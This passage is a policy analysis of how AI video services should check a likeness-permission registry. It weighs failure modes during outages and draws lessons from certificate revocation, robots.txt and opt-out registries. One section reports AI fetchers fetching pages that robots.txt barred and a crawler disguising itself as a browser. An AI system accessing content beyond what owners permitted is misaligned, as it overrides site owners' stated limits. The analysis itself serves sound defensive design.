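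If *H* is 20 times *B*, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A consumer app whose users ask for videos of people who have never registered will be far above that, so it should fail closed. A tool for studios that have already signed their actors might be below it.

*B* is usually smaller than it looks, because an outage delays most work without canceling it. If an ad is worth $20,000 to the company and an unauthorized version would do $50,000 of harm, the threshold is 29% when refusing means losing the ad for good. If refusing only delays the ad by a day and the delay costs $500, the threshold falls to about 1%.

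The service also has to estimate *p* for the requests that go unanswered, because it may differ from *p* for ordinary traffic. Suppose 2% of a studio tool's requests normally lack permission. That is below the threshold of 4.8%, so failing open looks right. An attacker then floods the registry with traffic until it stops responding, and submits 100 requests to depict people who have refused. If 1,000 ordinary requests arrive in the same period, 120 of the 1,100 lack permission. That is 11%, so failing open is now the wrong choice. The problem is worse if the attacker can make a single lookup time out, for example by submitting a very long name, because nearly every unanswered request then comes from the attacker.

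Failing closed removes that reward for attackers but creates another, because the same flood of traffic would stop every licensed campaign on every service that relies on the registry. Without forging anything, a rival could time the attack for the day of a product launch, or a criminal could demand money to end it.

### How many requests go unanswered

A registry that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. A service that makes 10 million checks a day makes 300 million in that period, so about 300,000 of them get no answer. With *H* at 20 times *B*, the two failure modes compare as follows:

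| Share lacking permission | Fail open: unauthorized generations | Fail open: total loss | Fail closed: permitted requests refused | Fail closed: total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6,000 | 120,000*B* | 294,000 | 294,000*B* |
| 10% | 30,000 | 600,000*B* | 270,000 | 270,000*B* |

Using more registries also increases the number of unanswered checks. If permissions are spread over five competing registries, a service needs answers from all five to be sure that none holds a refusal. If each is up 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all five are up 0.999⁵ of the time, or about 99.5%. Unanswered checks then rise to about 1.5 million per 30 days.

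Copies of the same registry have the opposite effect. Two independent copies are both down one millionth of the time, so a service that needs an answer from only one of them would have about 300 unanswered checks. But copies that share a hosting company or network provider often fail together.

### Why browsers carried on

Web browsers provide the closest long-running precedent for this problem. If a thief steals the secret key behind a website's certificate, the certification authority that issued the certificate can revoke it before it expires, but browsers need a way to learn that it has been revoked. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser queries a server run by the authority about that one certificate, and the server returns a signed "good", "revoked" or "unknown". A permission check likewise requires an answer from a third party before the software can proceed.

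Most browsers failed open, a policy called soft-fail. Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome, explains why in *No, don't enable revocation checking*, a 2014 post on his blog ImperialViolet. Connections sometimes fail for no particular reason, and a browser that refused each time would show its users more errors. Hotel Wi-Fi often blocks everything except its own login page, which may itself need a certificate check. If every browser failed closed, attackers could take down large parts of the web by taking down an authority's OCSP server, so authorities would have to pay for much stronger defenses. Cloudflare's *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters* adds that authorities specialize in trust and accountability, not necessarily in keeping servers running. A nonprofit registry that enrolls people for free may also lack that expertise.

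Langley nevertheless thought that failing open made the check useless. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), he compared it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To exploit a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic, for instance by running a fake Wi-Fi network. That attacker can usually block the OCSP query too, so the check fails when it is needed.

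This objection applies only partly to a generation service. The service normally runs in a data center, and users can't cut its connection to the registry. Langley made an exception for the similar case of checking signatures on downloaded programs. An attacker can email someone a bad program without controlling their network, so even a check that fails open forces the attacker to do more work. The objection applies in full to software that generates images on the user's own computer, because that user can turn off the Wi-Fi.

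Other researchers, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), argue in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* that browsers should fail closed, because visible failures would inform users of the risk and make customers complain to certificate authorities with unreliable servers. They also address attacks on those servers, pointing out that the answers can be cached and distributed through existing large delivery networks.

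A likeness registry could follow that advice by signing its answers in advance and placing copies with several hosting companies. It would have to give up one-time numbers and rely on a short expiry time instead.

### What researchers measured

Liu and colleagues used 74 scans of the internet from October 2013 to March 2015 and found that over 8% of certificates had been revoked. The period included Heartbleed, a software flaw that led many site owners to replace certificates as a precaution. Almost 1% of the certificates that websites were still presenting had been revoked.

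They then tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system against 244 certificate setups. None of the mobile browsers checked for revocation, so for many users the choice between failing open and failing closed never arose. On desktop computers, every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a website's certificate when it couldn't find out whether the certificate had been revoked.

In *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, Chung, Lok and colleagues sent 14,634 queries every hour to 536 OCSP servers from six cities or regions around the world, from April to September 2018. On average, 1.7% of the queries failed. At that rate, a service that makes 10 million checks a day would get no answer to about 5.1 million checks in 30 days, 17 times as many as at 99.9% availability. The average includes some servers that were broken for months and two that never answered. Logs from the delivery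 network Akamai, which covered about 60 hours and roughly 20 servers, showed no failures.

Over a third of the servers (36.8%) had at least one outage, typically lasting a couple of hours. Servers often failed together. When Comodo's OCSP server stopped answering in April 2018, 14 others connected to Comodo's systems also went down, and about 163,000 popular websites had no working revocation check for two hours. The outage was visible from Oregon, Sydney and Seoul but not from the other three locations, so a registry's own monitoring may show a healthy server while some of its customers get no answer.

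Eight servers persistently sent malformed answers, including empty replies, a bare "0" and web page code. A generation service has to treat such a reply as no answer. If its software reads an empty reply as "no record" and the service uses default allow, it will treat every depiction as permitted while a broken registry is sending empty replies.

### Answers that arrive in advance

Browser makers and certification authorities have since tried to avoid having the browser query the authority at the moment of connection. With OCSP stapling, the website fetches a signed answer about its own certificate ahead of time and sends both to the browser. The browser makes no query, so it loses no time and the authority doesn't learn who is visiting. But most browsers still connect if the answer is missing, so an attacker can leave it out.

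An extension called Must-Staple closed this gap by marking the certificate so that the browser must reject it without a stapled answer. Chung and colleagues found the mark on only 0.02% of valid certificates in 2018. Firefox was the only major browser that supported it, though not on iPhones, and neither of the two web server programs they tested handled stapling correctly. A site owner who chose Must-Staple therefore risked locking out visitors because of a bug in the server software. Let's Encrypt announced in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* that it would reject requests for Must-Staple certificates from 7 May 2025.

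Stapling would suit likeness permissions better. The cosmetics company could ask the registry each morning for a signed permission that covers its campaign and attach it to every request. There are far fewer generation services than websites, and the company has a commercial reason to keep its permission current.

A list of revocations can be pushed to clients in advance, so that they don't depend on a live query. Chrome has regularly received such a list for certificates through its update system since 2012. An attacker can still block the update, but Langley noted that they would have to keep blocking it from the moment of revocation, whereas they need to block a live query only briefly, during the attack. The drawback was that the list covered few revocations. Liu and colleagues found 0.35% of revocations on Chrome's list in 2015, and Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) puts the figure at about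 1%.

Mozilla's system, CRLite, compresses all revocations, roughly four million, into a download that averages 300 kilobytes a day. Firefox updates this data every 12 hours and searches it on the user's computer, so the check doesn't reveal to any outside party which sites the user visits. Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users in 2025 and began switching off OCSP.

A registry could push a similar list of withdrawn permissions to every service. During an outage, a service could then check that a permission it already holds had not been withdrawn as of the last update. The list wouldn't help with a person whose permission the service has never seen, because someone who never gave permission wouldn't be on the list either.

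### The end of OCSP and the move to short lifetimes

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, because each query revealed to the authority which website a particular internet address was visiting. The service also took considerable resources. At its peak it handled about 340 billion queries a month, or over 140,000 a second, with the help of a delivery network that Akamai donated. Google's certification authority postponed its own removal of OCSP to May 2026 because some customers still depended on it, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

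A likeness registry would have a much lighter load. A service making ten million checks a day would average about 116 a second, so it would take some 1,200 such services to match Let's Encrypt's peak. Speed also matters less. Langley complained that a typical OCSP check took 300 milliseconds, which is noticeable when a page is loading but trivial when a video takes three minutes to make. But the privacy objection still applies, because live queries reveal to the registry whom a studio is thinking of hiring.

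Certification authorities are shortening the life of certificates so that a stolen one expires soon even if nobody hears about the theft. Since January 2026, Let's Encrypt has offered everyone certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, describes revocation as unreliable and notes that without short-lived certificates, a compromised certificate could endanger users for up to 90 days. The six-day certificates are optional because not every site owner has automated renewal. The default is still 90 days, but Let's Encrypt has committed to a maximum of 45 days by February 2028 (*Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*), ahead of an industry limit of 47 days in March 2029.

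The same idea works for permissions. If a signed permission lasts *V* hours and the company renews it every *R* hours, the company always has a valid one during an outage shorter than *V* − *R* hours. A three-day permission renewed daily would cover an outage of up to two days. But a service that relies on that permission alone can keep depicting Ellery for up to three days after Ellery withdraws it. With a six-day permission and 40 requests an hour, the service could make up to 5,760 unwanted clips. The service should therefore query the registry first and use the signed permission only when it gets no answer.

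Ellery can't file a withdrawal while the registry is completely down, and no expiry time solves that problem. The operator needs a separate way to accept urgent withdrawals and pass them on to services, even if it is only a staffed phone line.

### Apple's outage in 2020

A check that fails open can still stop people from working. When somebody opens an app, macOS uses OCSP to check with Apple that the developer's certificate is still valid. On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released macOS Big Sur, the server behind these checks went down for several hours, and users couldn't open their apps (The Eclectic Light Company, *Is Apple keeping its promises over online OCSP certificate checks?*, 2021).

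The developer Jeff Johnson traced the fault to a background process that was trying to reach Apple's server. According to AppleInsider's *Apple system issue causing app install runtime problems*, blocking that connection or disconnecting the Mac from the internet fixed the problem. The check was designed to let apps open if it failed. Apparently the server was reachable but overloaded, so the Mac kept waiting for a reply instead of treating the check as failed.

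A generation service therefore needs a time limit as well as a failure mode. It could wait five seconds, retry once and then use its fallback. After, say, 50 failures in a row, it should stop querying for a minute so that users don't have to wait and the registry can recover. The service should implement these rules in ordinary code.

### A missing file and a failing server

The robots.txt standard has separate rules for an absent policy and an unreachable one. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, consider a crawler that tries to fetch a site's file and fails. If the server replies with an error code from 400 to 499, such as the familiar "404 not found", the crawler may visit the whole site. If the server returns a code from 500 to 599, which signals a fault of its own, or the network fails, the crawler must assume that the site forbids everything. This combines default allow with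 failing closed. (Whether crawlers obey is another matter.)

Codes 429 ("too many requests") and 403 ("forbidden") both fall in the range that lets the crawler in. A registry's interface should not copy this rule. If the registry limits how many queries a service may send, a user could push the service over the limit with a burst of requests, and the next lookup would return an error that the software might read as "no record". The software should conclude that there is no record only when the registry returns an explicit, signed response saying so.

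Koster and colleagues also say that a crawler should not use a saved copy of the file for more than 24 hours unless the file is unreachable. If the file stays unreachable for a long time, such as 30 days, the crawler may either keep using its copy or treat the file as missing, which would allow it to visit everything.

That last rule would be dangerous for likenesses. If a registry ran out of money and closed, every refusal in it would turn into a permission a month later. Refusals should stay in force after the registry closes, which it could arrange by leaving a final signed copy with another organization. Permissions should lapse on their expiry dates.

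### Choosing a fallback

Refusing and proceeding are not the only possibilities. A service that gets no answer has five reasonable fallbacks:

| Fallback | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Nothing | An attack on the registry halts licensed work |
| Use a recent cached answer | An earlier query about the same person and purpose | Misses a withdrawal made since |
| Accept an unexpired signed permission | A user who obtained one beforehand | Misses a withdrawal until the permission expires |
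| Offer a version without the person | A request that works with somebody invented | The result may resemble the person anyway |
| Queue the request | A user who can wait | No help with a deadline |

Cached answers make failing open much safer. *F-PKI* (2021), a proposal for more flexible web certificates, recommends that software which fails open keep earlier answers until they expire, so that an attacker can't erase a known restriction by blocking the connection. A service that received "prohibited" for Ellery yesterday should keep refusing today, however long the registry is down. An old "allowed" is less reliable. Langley described how an attacker can save a "good" answer from before a revocation and present it until it expires, and a user with a withdrawn permission could do the same during an outage. If the service checks the permission against the last pushed list of withdrawals, this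 works only for withdrawals too recent to be on the list.

A service that queues requests during an outage should release them gradually when the registry comes back. At 10 million checks a day, a 43-minute outage leaves about 300,000 requests waiting. Sending them all at once could bring the registry down again, while spreading them over an hour adds only about 83 queries a second to the usual 116. The service should also check permission when it runs each request, rather than rely on the record as it stood when the request joined the queue.

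The best fallback depends on what the user wants to make.

For **intimate imagery**, the service should refuse unless it has a fresh answer from the registry. If an image made without permission does 10,000 times as much harm as a delay, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and no service can be that sure of an old permission. A performer who licenses such material can wait until the registry is back, but someone whose former partner has uploaded her photograph can't undo the result.

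**Advertising.** Most campaigns take weeks to plan, so the cosmetics company can usually wait in the queue. If it has a deadline, it can obtain a signed permission in advance, which the service can accept during an outage if the latest list shows no withdrawal. The service should record that it relied on the permission, check again once the registry responds, and tell the company to pull the ad if Ellery had withdrawn her permission. The service could also offer to make the ad with an invented woman. It would then need to check that she doesn't look like Ellery, and in New York the ad would need a disclosure that the performer is synthetic.

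**Satire.** The service can still make a satirical clip of a senator that it would make even if the senator's record were marked "prohibited". If it refused such clips during an outage, anyone able to overload the registry in the week before an election could block satire of every candidate. If the service would make a realistic clip only with permission, it should wait for the registry to respond, even if the user has labeled the clip a parody.

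Users who want to depict themselves can give permission directly, without the registry. The service can check that an uploaded photograph shows the user by comparing it with a short live recording, then accept the user's agreement on the spot. Since a live check can be fooled, as Sora's was, the service should allow only ordinary videos this way and refuse intimate ones until the registry answers.

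## Whether voluntary signals are honored: robots.txt and opt-out registries

Even a registry that never goes down can help Marta Ellery only if the video service queries it, and joining is voluntary. Website owners have relied on a voluntary signal, robots.txt, for three decades, and researchers have measured how often software follows it. Opt-out registries in other fields provide some evidence of what changes when the law requires companies to check. None of this evidence concerns people's likenesses, so it applies to permission checks only by analogy.

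### A request that blocks nothing

Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994, when a badly written crawler could overload a small website. The file lists the paths that crawlers should avoid, but a crawler that never requests the file, or reads it and ignores it, can still fetch those pages. Koster and colleagues state in the 2022 version of the standard that the rules are not a form of access authorization.

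Search engines had a reason to comply anyway. Site owners wanted visitors, so a search engine that sent them visitors could expect to be let in. AI answers weaken that bargain. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a successor to robots.txt, cites a Pew study of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary search result in 15% of visits without an AI summary and 8% of visits with one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits with one. Many site owners have responded by refusing AI crawlers. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the restricted share of text in large training collections rose from almost none to over 5%, and to over a quarter for text from the best-maintained sites. The proposal describes robots.txt as a preference signal that is being used as a licensing system.

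A likeness registry gives services less reason to comply. A service that honors Ellery's refusal has to turn down a customer's request, and it gets nothing from Ellery in return.

### What crawlers did with the rules

Hutiri and colleagues cite measurements from 2025 in which bots complied less as robots.txt rules became stricter. Many bots checked the file infrequently, and some malicious ones posed as bots that faced fewer restrictions. The data covered 130 self-declared bots over 40 days in one university's web logs, so the exact rates may not hold for a shop or a newspaper. The pattern makes sense, though, because a crawler that obeys a total ban loses access to the whole site, whereas slowing down only delays it. Companies may likewise be more willing to honor a registry record that requires a credit line than one that prohibits every use.

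A crawler can pose as another program because it chooses the name it gives. A registry can prevent this by issuing each service a secret key for its queries, but that won't help with a service that never queries the registry.

Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, searched 582,281 robots.txt files from popular domains for the names of 18 crawlers linked to language models. About 7% of the files named at least one. Owners who objected to AI often left some crawlers unblocked. Of 98 sites whose written terms forbid AI training, 43 fully barred OpenAI's GPTBot, 18 gave full access to all 13 of the crawlers examined, and none barred all 13. The study also found 1,583 domains that barred GPTBot but admitted CCBot, which gathers pages for Common Crawl, a collection that many developers train on. An owner has to know each crawler's name to refuse it individually. A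 likeness record that applies to every service avoids this work, provided that Ellery doesn't have to repeat it in several registries.

The same researchers tested compliance on their own server. They barred ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, from one folder, and then asked ChatGPT to summarize a page inside it. The log for 28 March 2025 shows that the bot requested robots.txt and, within the same second, the forbidden page. At the time, OpenAI told site owners in its documentation that they could use the file to opt out. This was only one logged visit to one server, but it rules out the explanation that the bot hadn't requested the file containing the rule.

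Their evidence that models had memorized text from restricted sites is weaker. Gemini 1.0 Pro closely reproduced 112 of 1,796 sentences, but the prompts for commercial models listed words the sentence had to include. The text could also have reached Google through a license, a copy on another site or a crawl before the ban.

### Assistants that fetch pages for a user

A permission check begins with a user's request, so bots that fetch pages on a user's behalf are a closer precedent than crawlers that gather training data. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested such bots from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on two websites they controlled, sending requests through the companies' APIs between September and November 2026. Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's fetcher never requested the file, and the researchers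 could not attribute any request for it to xAI's fetcher.

Both websites allowed all crawlers, so the test measured which fetchers read robots.txt, not whether they would obey a ban. But a fetcher that doesn't read the file can comply with it only by accident. xAI's fetcher also identified itself as an ordinary browser and sent requests from more than a thousand networks, so a site owner has no name to list for it in robots.txt.

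OpenAI no longer makes the promise that Cui and colleagues tested. Its documentation now states that because a human initiates these visits, "robots.txt rules may not apply". This argument has some merit, since the standard covers automatic crawlers and doesn't mention fetches that a user triggers. But a video service could likewise argue that the marketing team asked for Ellery and the service only carried out the request. A company that joins a likeness registry should therefore have to promise explicitly to check requests from users, in a contract that it can't rewrite by editing a web page.

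OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also reused pages fetched for one user to answer other users' questions, and largely ignored the header that limits how long a copy may be reused. After a page changed, the old version could appear in answers for about 30 minutes at OpenAI and for a day or more at the other two. Services could ignore an expiry time on a permission record just as easily. Because one fetch can supply many answers, the site owner's log doesn't show how often the page was used. A registry's log will have the same gap if services store its replies, because a service could query once about Ellery and then generate many clips of Ellery.

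These results may date quickly. In mid-October, partway through the study, Anthropic began fetching pages marked "no-store" afresh on the researchers' own sites.

In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked out which crawlers supply which chatbots. They built 20 websites that gave each visiting crawler different invented facts about people, such as their home towns, and then asked chatbots about those people. If a chatbot repeated the facts given to one crawler, its material had come from that crawler. Of the 18 chatbots that gave usable answers, six repeated facts given to visitors that had identified themselves as ordinary browsers, and ten repeated facts given to the search crawlers of Google, Microsoft or Brave, in some cases without any publicly documented arrangement.

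The researchers then took the sites offline and, in a separate test, left them up with a robots.txt file that barred all crawlers. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning the content in both tests, so a later refusal may have little effect on material that has already spread. The results don't prove that anyone broke a rule, because crawlers had collected the pages before the ban.

In 2025, Cloudflare tested whether the AI search company Perplexity honored bans on crawling. It registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all bots from the start and asked Perplexity about the sites. In August it reported that Perplexity had returned detailed content from them, partly by using a crawler disguised as the Chrome browser. Perplexity disputed the finding and said that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's.

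Likeness services have supply chains too. An advertising app may send the face cream prompt to another company's video model, and each company may assume the other has checked the registry. Participation rules should make one of them responsible for checking, preferably the company running the model, since many apps can use the same model.

### What the newer web signals add

Site owners can use robots.txt to ask a crawler to stay away from a page, but they can't make the request depend on why the crawler is visiting. According to *terms.txt*, over a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes, so a rule meant to stop AI training can also remove a site from search results.

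Cloudflare's Content Signals, introduced in September 2025, let site owners state separate preferences for search, AI training and "ai-input", which means feeding a page into a model to produce an answer. The ai-input signal is the nearest web equivalent of a permission at inference time. The AI Preferences drafts from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, cover similar purposes. Hutiri and colleagues note that the IETF preferences can be attached to a site, a page or a single piece of content, while Content Signals apply to a whole site.

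The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) lets a publisher permit a use for certain countries or kinds of user, charge for each visit, or require the crawler to obtain a license from a server first. It also defines ways to authenticate licensed crawlers and encrypt files, so a publisher can withhold content from crawlers without a license. These protections are optional, and a site that publishes only its licensing terms still relies on crawlers to follow them voluntarily.

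The rules for reusing old copies of permission terms are too loose for likenesses. A crawler may rely on RSL terms for 30 days before checking them again, unless the publisher sets another limit, which can't be shorter than one day. At 40 requests an hour for Ellery, a 30-day interval would allow an average of 14,400 clips, and a maximum of 28,800, after she withdrew permission.

AI companies have committed to robots.txt more clearly than to its successors. Signatories to the copyright chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, promise to follow robots.txt when they crawl the web for training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The promise concerns training, which may be why companies still differ over whether to follow robots.txt when a user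 asks for a page to be visited.

Support for RSL comes mainly from publishers and web companies rather than AI developers. Its specification lists editors from Condé Nast, Ziff Davis, Yahoo, O'Reilly Media, Automattic and Fastly, among others, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. Publishers' wish to set terms doesn't show that AI developers will read them. The IETF's drafts are unfinished, so companies have no final standard to adopt. As with the Human Consent Registry, far more organizations have endorsed these signals than have promised to obey them.

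Site owners who don't want to wait can block crawlers at the network, though Ellery can't block a video service this way. In July 2025, Cloudflare offered to write customers' robots.txt files for them and to block AI bots on the parts of a site that carry ads (Cloudflare, 2025). *Robotcop*, by Martinho, Allen and Duarte, describes a Cloudflare tool that shows owners which AI services are ignoring their robots.txt files and turns the broken rules into network blocks.

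### Four registries for refusing

People can register a refusal in several other fields, under very different rules.

| Registry | Who must check | How often | What identifies the entry | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spawning's Do Not Train | Nobody; some AI developers volunteer | When they assemble training data | Web address of an image, or a whole domain | None |
| US National Do Not Call Registry | Most telemarketers | At least every 31 days | Phone number | Up to $53,088 per call (2025) |
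| California's DROP | Registered data brokers | At least every 45 days | Scrambled personal details, such as an email address | $200 per request per day |
| StopNCII | Nobody; some platforms volunteer | Set by each platform | Fingerprint of an intimate image | None from the registry |

Spawning, a company founded by artists, opened a site in 2022 where people could search a large training dataset for their work and mark it as off limits. That December, Stability AI promised to honor the requests in Stable Diffusion 3. By March 2023 the registry covered about 80 million works, many of them entered in bulk through platforms such as Shutterstock. Stability AI did not publish Stable Diffusion 3's training data, so outsiders couldn't check whether the company had removed the works.

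The registry identified images by web address, so a copy of the same painting on another site needed its own entry. Ars Technica tried the system in December 2022 and was able to opt out images without proving that it owned them. The missing ownership check matters less in a list that holds only refusals. Entries added after a model was finished could only affect the next one.

**The Do Not Call Registry** is backed by law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened it in June 2003, and by September 2024 it held over 253 million phone numbers. In a Harris poll from January 2004, three months after enforcement began, 92% of people who had signed up said they were getting fewer sales calls, and 25% said they were getting none. The poll relied on memory, but respondents are unlikely to have imagined a change that large.

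The registry did much less to stop callers who were already breaking the law. Cheap internet calling and false caller IDs let them reach millions of people from abroad, and in the year to September 2021 the FTC received about 3.4 million complaints about robocalls. Three years later the figure had fallen to 1.1 million, but phone companies had meanwhile started to authenticate caller IDs, and regulators had pursued the firms that carry illegal calls into the country, so the drop can't be credited to the registry alone.

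The U.S. National Do Not Call Registry's treatment of mistakes is worth copying. A company isn't liable for a call made in error if it has written procedures, trains its staff, keeps records and used a list no more than 31 days old. This gives companies a reason to check the registry. Adding a number online takes only an email confirmation, but removing one requires a call from that phone, so an impostor can add an unwanted refusal more easily than cancel a real one.

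DROP, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, lets Californians send one deletion request to every data broker registered with the state. Over 500 brokers were registered when the platform opened in January 2026. Data brokers sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, so most people couldn't name the companies they would otherwise have to write to. Ellery would have the same problem trying to contact every generation service.

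Brokers had to begin processing requests on 1 August 2026, which is too recent for much of a compliance record, and independent audits don't start until 2028. But the state had already shown it would enforce registration. In 2025 it fined the company behind National Public Data $46,000, or $200 a day, for registering 230 days late. The same daily rate applies to each deletion request, so a broker that ignored 100,000 requests would owe $20 million for every day of delay.

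Each broker downloads scrambled identifiers, scrambles its own records in the same way, and compares the two. If an identifier matches several people, as a shared family phone number might, the broker must stop selling the data of all of them. Similarly, a likeness service that can't tell which of two Marta Ellerys a user means could refuse the request until it knows. The process is slow, however, because a broker may take 45 days to collect a request and another 45 to act on it.

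StopNCII helps adults stop others from sharing their intimate images without consent. The British charity SWGfL launched it in December 2021 with support from Meta. The software computes a fingerprint of the image on the person's own device and sends only the fingerprint to participating platforms, which look for matching uploads. Microsoft reported in September 2024 that it had acted on 268,899 images in Bing's image search by the end of August. The system therefore finds real material, but the compliance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many matching images remained.

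The fingerprint still matches after resizing and compression, though heavy cropping can defeat it. Someone could submit an ordinary picture to get it removed, so platforms check matches against their own rules. A person who changes their mind can withdraw the case with a number and PIN. The largest gap for AI is that the system matches a particular picture rather than the person in it, so each new fake an abuser generates needs a new fingerprint.

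StopNCII is voluntary, but since May 2026 the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. A platform that already compares image fingerprints has most of what it needs to find those copies.

### What goes with compliance

For registries that impose legal duties, there is clearer evidence that companies change their behavior, or at least there are clearer ways to force them to. But a legal duty is useful only if somebody can detect violations, and an unwanted phone call is unusually easy to detect because the victim answers it.

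If the FTC penalized one illegal call in 10,000, at $53,088 a call, the expected penalty would be $5.31 per call, probably more than a typical sales call earns. If the subject of a private AI clip found out about one such clip in 10,000, and California's minimum of $750 applied, the expected cost would be 7.5 cents per clip. A service that earns 10 cents from each clip would therefore make money by ignoring her refusal. The incentives for an advertisement that millions of people see are much closer to those for the phone call. If the subject has an even chance of finding the advertisement, the expected cost is at least $375, before any claim on the profits. Ellery should therefore expect better compliance with her record for advertising than for clips that users keep to themselves.

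Records of queries can partly make up for the lack of visible violations. Telemarketers and data brokers download lists through accounts, so the authorities can see who never downloaded one. A likeness registry could also record which services query it, but a service that queries may still ignore the answer. To test for this, an auditor could recruit actors to set their records to "prohibited", then ask each service for an ad depicting each actor. If a service produced 12 of 50 such ads, the registry could publish the result. Cloudflare's dashboard similarly shows website owners which companies' crawlers break their rules.

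A free likeness registry also has a cost advantage over the Do Not Call registry, which charges telemarketers for data beyond the first five area codes. The larger cost for a generation service is the revenue it loses by refusing requests, which a better interface won't reduce.

This evidence doesn't establish that legal duties, audits or visible violations cause compliance, because four registries are a tiny sample and they differ in nearly every respect. Do Not Call deals with exact phone numbers and calls that recipients notice, while Spawning deals with copies of pictures inside a secret training set. Legislators may also pass laws where compliance is already practical, or where the regulated companies are easy to find. The figures also measure different things, since the Harris poll covers people's impressions, the FTC counts complaints and Microsoft counts images it removed.

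The university's measurements come closer to an experiment, because the researchers changed the robots.txt rules and watched how bots responded. A registry could go further by choosing at random which participating services to audit each month. If the audited services then produced fewer prohibited clips than the rest, the audits would probably be the cause.

### Users and services that will never check

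One objection is that the people who do the most harm will never query a registry. Venable warns that bad-faith companies can decline to query the registry or find ways around it, and that even wide adoption may achieve little if AI services can get similar content elsewhere. A person running a downloaded model at home can skip the check without acting in bad faith, because the software has no connection to a registry.

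In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute reported finding nearly 35,000 downloadable add-ons for making images of identifiable people. These had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total. About 96% depicted women, and many were intended for making sexual images.

But hosted services also account for a great deal of use, including harmful use. OpenAI reported that over 130 million people made more than 700 million images in the first week or so after it added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that xAI's Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. The estimate doesn't separate real people from invented ones, so we can't use it to work out how many permissions a registry would have checked. Still, these images came from a company that has a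 known address and controls its own servers, and users didn't need to install anything.

These figures don't show what share of all unpermitted likenesses come from hosted services. Download counts don't measure how many images people make, most ChatGPT pictures show nobody in particular, and no one can count what people make on their own computers. The share probably varies by purpose. Most advertising is likely to go through hosted services, because a cosmetics company wants a supplier that can bill it and be held liable. A man making sexual images of a former girlfriend has more reason to hide, so he may run a model on his own computer instead.

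Some users will also switch to another tool after a refusal. Let *s* be the share of unpermitted requests that go to services which check, *q* the chance that the check stops one, and *m* the share of refused users who then make the clip elsewhere. The number of unpermitted clips falls by a fraction *s* × *q* × (1 − *m*). If 70% of the requests go to participating services, the check stops 90% of them, and 30% of refused users go elsewhere, the reduction is about 44%. If 80% of refused users go elsewhere, it is under 13%. *m* may be close to zero for people making a casual joke and close to one for determined abusers.

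The companies that distribute downloadable models can make that move harder. The model-sharing site Civitai banned add-ons depicting real people in May 2025 under pressure from its payment processors. Users kept the files they had already downloaded, but the ban made the add-ons harder for newcomers to find. Social platforms can also check a clip when somebody uploads it, whatever software made it. They could match faces against a likeness registry, with the errors and privacy problems of searching for strangers, or compare the clip's digital fingerprint with those of known fakes, as StopNCII does. Either check would give Ellery a second chance to enforce her refusal against someone who never intended to ask permission.
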